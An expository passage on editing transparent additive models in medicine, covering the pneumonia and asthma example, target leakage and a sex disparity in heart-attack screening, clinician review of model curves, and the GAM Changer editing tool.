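Only 451 of the test patients died, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because medical experts had cut its continuous features into ranges. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01, most of its lead over logistic regression. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best of the project's old neural networks.

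The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, which was visible in the second of its 56 graphs. An analyst can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example below, a hospital treats patients at home if their predicted risk is under 8%.

| Asthma term | Contribution | Total (log-odds) | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | −0.3 | −2.5 | 7.6% | Home |
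| Deleted | 0 | −2.2 | 10.0% | Hospital |
| Redrawn | +0.3 | −1.9 | 13.0% | Hospital |

The model's terms are centred, so deleting one leaves the average log-odds unchanged. Deleting the asthma term is also safer than retraining without the asthma feature, because retraining could let related features such as wheezing absorb part of the pattern, where it would be harder to find.

The other graphs also showed suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma, and researchers on the 1990s project had noticed neither effect. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently recorded every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

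The intensive-care explanation for the asthma pattern is plausible, but later evidence complicates it. In *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, Zein and Erzurum (2017) compared 23,386 American hospital patients with asthma and 203,603 without, all with pneumonia or one of two other types of infection. Those with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital, yet they were also less likely to enter intensive care. The researchers suspect that asthma primes the immune system against infection. Montull, Moreno and colleagues, in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia*, offer another possibility, since the 139 patients with asthma among their 4,079 pneumonia patients were nine years younger on average and less severely ill on admission.

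Hospital practice may have changed since the 1980s, so these studies do not refute the original explanation. They also do not show that patients with asthma would be safe at home. Deleting the term is a reasonable precaution whichever explanation is right. Redrawing it to show a particular extra risk would require data on patients treated outside hospital.

### Features that give away the answer

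The second case is the heart-attack screening study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues. Of the 442,067 Americans in their 2022 survey data, 25,108 (5.7%) reported having had a heart attack. The researchers trained ten models to identify these people, ranging from logistic regression to tabular foundation models. With all 39 features, every model had an AUROC of about 0.89, in line with earlier studies of the same survey.

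Two of the features recorded whether the person had ever been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease and whether they had ever had a chest CT scan. Doctors may make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack. Using a consequence of the outcome to predict the outcome is called target leakage. Testing on held-out cases does not reveal it, because those cases contain the same features. The analyst has to check whether each value would be known at the time of a real prediction.

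The table shows what happened to four of the ten models as the researchers removed suspect features. TabICL is a tabular foundation model.

| Features | Logistic regression | Boosting machine | CatBoost | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.8911 | 0.8927 | 0.8933 | 0.8933 |
| Without the diagnosis and the scan | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8439 | 0.8440 |
| Also without earlier stroke | 0.8326 | 0.8354 | 0.8362 | 0.8359 |
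| Only 15 that need no contact with a doctor | 0.8192 | 0.8225 | 0.8224 | 0.8222 |

Removing the diagnosis and the scan lowered every model's score by about 0.05, far more than the difference between any two models. Part of that drop may reflect the loss of real predictive information, since angina can also precede a heart attack and the survey does not record which came first. Some leakage probably remains, because difficulty walking and general health are still among the 37 features, and a heart attack can worsen both. The survey also counts only heart attacks that people survived and know they had, so the results give little evidence of how well the models would predict future heart attacks.

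With the 37 features, the boosting machine was within 0.001 of TabICL, the most accurate model, and so inside the 0.005 margin that the researchers had set in advance. But logistic regression was also only 0.0035 behind TabICL, so the data had few complicated patterns for a black box to exploit, and this was not a demanding test of whether a transparent model can match one.

The difference in speed was much larger. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL, with its default settings, took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor. Both are fast enough for an annual survey, but TabICL would cost noticeably more to run in a service that scores people continuously.

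### Finding more of the women's cases

To use the model for screening, Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose a threshold above which it would flag a person. The threshold they chose caught at least 85% of cases in a validation set separate from the test data. On the test data, the model flagged 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women who had. Over five random splits of the data, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points.

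The researchers tried to close the gap by editing the boosting machine.

1. They identified every term that used sex, including the curve for sex itself and pairs such as sex with age.
2. In one version they halved these terms, and in another they deleted them.
3. In a third version, they edited the terms and then added a separate constant to the log-odds for each sex. They chose the constants on the validation set so that the model would find the same share of women's and men's cases.
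4. They tested each version on the held-out people.

They compared these edits with two standard methods that do not require a readable model. One uses a different threshold for each sex. The other, called reweighing, gives some groups of training cases more weight and refits the model. The table's false-alarm column gives the share of people without a heart attack whom the model flagged. The last column compares the share of flagged women who had had a heart attack with the same share for men.

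| Model and change | Gap in cases found | False alarms | Gap in correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine, unchanged | 0.128 | 32.1% | 0.038 |
| Sex terms halved | 0.041 | 33.0% | 0.062 |
| Sex terms deleted | 0.043 | 35.2% | 0.083 |
| Sex terms edited, constants adjusted | 0.010 | 33.6% | 0.070 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.013 | 33.7% | 0.070 |
| Reweighing | 0.009 | 33.8% | 0.069 |
| XGBoost, unchanged | 0.127 | 32.1% | 0.038 |
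| XGBoost, separate thresholds | 0.011 | 33.6% | 0.070 |
| XGBoost, reweighing | 0.012 | 33.9% | 0.069 |

The figures in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' paper suggest that deleting the sex terms overshot, reversing the gap between women and men. The paper instead concludes that deletion falls short because the model still uses features that differ between the sexes, such as height and smoking, and that these features carry most of the disparity. The table gives the size of each gap but not its direction. Suppose the sex terms lower women's scores by 0.8 relative to men's, while the other features raise them by 0.2. Women start 0.6 behind. Halving the sex terms leaves them 0.2 behind, and deleting the terms puts them 0.2 ahead, so the two edits leave gaps of the same size in opposite directions.

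The last column of the table supports this reading. The gap in correct flags is about 0.070 when the model finds equal shares of women's and men's cases. The gap is smaller after halving and larger after deletion, as expected if halving fell short of equality and deletion overshot it. In either case, deleting sex from a model does not make its errors equal.

Adjusting the constants works because it corrects whatever difference remains, in either direction. It is also nearly the same as using separate thresholds. For example, adding 0.5 to every woman's log-odds has the same effect as lowering the women's threshold from 0.50 to 0.38. So it is unsurprising that the two methods did equally well, and that separate thresholds also worked for XGBoost, a black box. The researchers argue that an edit to the model is easier to audit. But two thresholds are also easy to publish, so this case does not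 show that the repair requires a transparent model.

Every successful repair had drawbacks. False alarms rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and the gap between women and men in correct flags nearly doubled. Heart attacks are less common among women, so finding the same share of cases in women as in men means flagging more women who have not had one. The repaired model is also designed to treat a woman and a man with identical answers differently. Whoever approves the model has to decide whether that is acceptable.

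Closing the gaps between age groups would require a much larger increase in false alarms. The share of cases found differed by 0.597 between age groups. Using separate thresholds reduced this difference to 0.073 but raised false alarms from 31.6% to 44.1%.

An auditor with only post-hoc explanations would have had less to work with, because a good feature ranking can show that sex matters but does not provide a term to halve or delete. KernelSHAP recovered the boosting machine's own ranking only approximately, and LIME recovered it poorly. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, was applied to XGBoost instead, and its ranking agreed with the boosting machine's on about 94% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between the two models.

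### Who should review the curves

The researchers in the heart-attack study knew which terms to edit because they were looking for one particular problem, but a general review has to cover every graph. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) describe such a review at the University Hospital Münster in Germany, in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. Their boosting machine predicted which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. To keep the review manageable, they limited the model to 80 curves and five heat maps.

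The reviewers were a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the data, and the model's developer. Before they started, they agreed on four possible faults: a graph could reproduce unfair differences in care, reflect an accident of data collection, contradict medical knowledge, or be impossible to interpret. The review took four hours, about three minutes per graph. They found faults in 33 graphs and removed the 18 they thought would affect many patients.

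The physician who knew the data was especially useful for finding faults that medical knowledge alone could not reveal. Five of the deleted curves involved a blood-clotting test, and the team realised that the hospital had changed its measurement method in 2019. The curves reflected the old method and would have distorted the model's predictions for new patients.

The team also deleted all five heat maps because they could not work out what the maps meant clinically. The deletions did not reduce accuracy. The AUROC was 0.681 with the 80 curves alone, 0.646 after the researchers added the heat maps, and 0.680 after the review.

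The review also had weaknesses. Team members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they were more inclined to trust the model when a curve was hard to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have deleted different graphs. A hospital could measure how much the choice depends on the team by having two teams review the same model independently and comparing which graphs they delete.

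### Making, recording and retesting an edit

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that allows finer edits than deletion. A user can select part of a curve on screen and, without writing code, drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it, or make it rise or fall steadily. The program works with boosting machines from InterpretML.

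Wang and colleagues used it on a model of the same pneumonia data. They deleted the effect of asthma and corrected the curve for age, where predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100. There were few such patients, and a doctor on the team worried that the drop could deprive very old people of care. The team raised this part of the curve to the level for slightly younger patients. The program showed that the edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, turned two correct predictions into false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It also showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women.

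Several studies suggest a procedure for such edits.

1. **Fit first, then edit.** *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the most accurate model possible before experts prune or extend it. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which concerns ground movement, limits its edits to features whose physical effect experts understand.
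2. **Look at the cases behind a strange shape.** *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that detects storm clouds in satellite images. Its curve for brightness had a spike at low values, which the researchers first attributed to shadows. When they looked at the images, they found small, low clouds and dark areas instead, and flattened the spike.
3. **Choose the smallest edit that fixes the fault.** In a model of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a doctor wanted the risk to rise steadily with a child's breathing rate. A straight line would have done this but would also have erased a flat stretch that probably reflected milder lung illnesses. The team used isotonic regression, which kept the flat stretch.
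4. **Record the edit.** GAM Changer saves each edit with a time, an identifier and a note of the reason, and users can return to any earlier version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues export their edits as a log that software can read and reverse.
5. **Retest on new data.** The test should cover everyone, the people the edit affects, and each important group. In both of their medical examples, Wang and colleagues watched the effects of their edits on training cases, which is convenient but cannot replace a final test on unseen ones.

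An overall figure can hide large differences between groups. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also had their model give a set of possible answers for each person ("heart attack", "no heart attack" or both), aiming for 90% of the sets to contain the correct answer. The model met this target overall, but only 82% of the sets for people aged 60 and over contained the correct answer. Calibrating each age and sex group separately raised that figure to 90%, but the model then answered "both" for 71% of the older people.

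The researchers also applied their models, without refitting them, to 430,755 people from the following year's survey, using 34 features that appeared in both years. The boosting machine's AUROC fell only from 0.8411 to 0.8395, and the model still detected 86% of cases at the old threshold. This test covered the unedited model, so an organisation that edits its model would need to repeat the test.

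### How an edit can do harm

An edit changes one term and leaves the others unchanged, which is risky when two terms depend on each other. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the model had the curves 2*x*₁ and −*x*₂ for two nearly identical readings. A doctor might delete the curve for *x*₂ because it suggests that high blood pressure is healthy. A patient with a value of 1 on both readings would then get a contribution of 2 instead of 1, doubling the effect of blood pressure in the model. Reviewers should check for concurvity before they edit, and refit the model if they find it.

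People can also disagree about what counts as a fault. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try their program on a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five of them thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised these applicants' scores anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. A log should record that change as a judgement about fairness, not as a correction of the data.

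The right edit can depend on which mistakes are worse. In the sepsis model, the doctor raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings even though many of them were probably measurement errors, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, they might have edited in the other direction.

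The same tools also let someone add or hide a bias. One data scientist worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". An edit history makes this easier to detect, but only if someone other than the editor reads it.

Accuracy on old records cannot show whether an edit was right. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma died less often, so deleting the asthma term should make the model slightly less accurate on test patients from the same hospitals. The benefit would appear only when doctors used the model to decide whom to admit. Wang and colleagues therefore argue for judging an edited model by its results in use, and planned a long-term study of their sepsis model in a large hospital.
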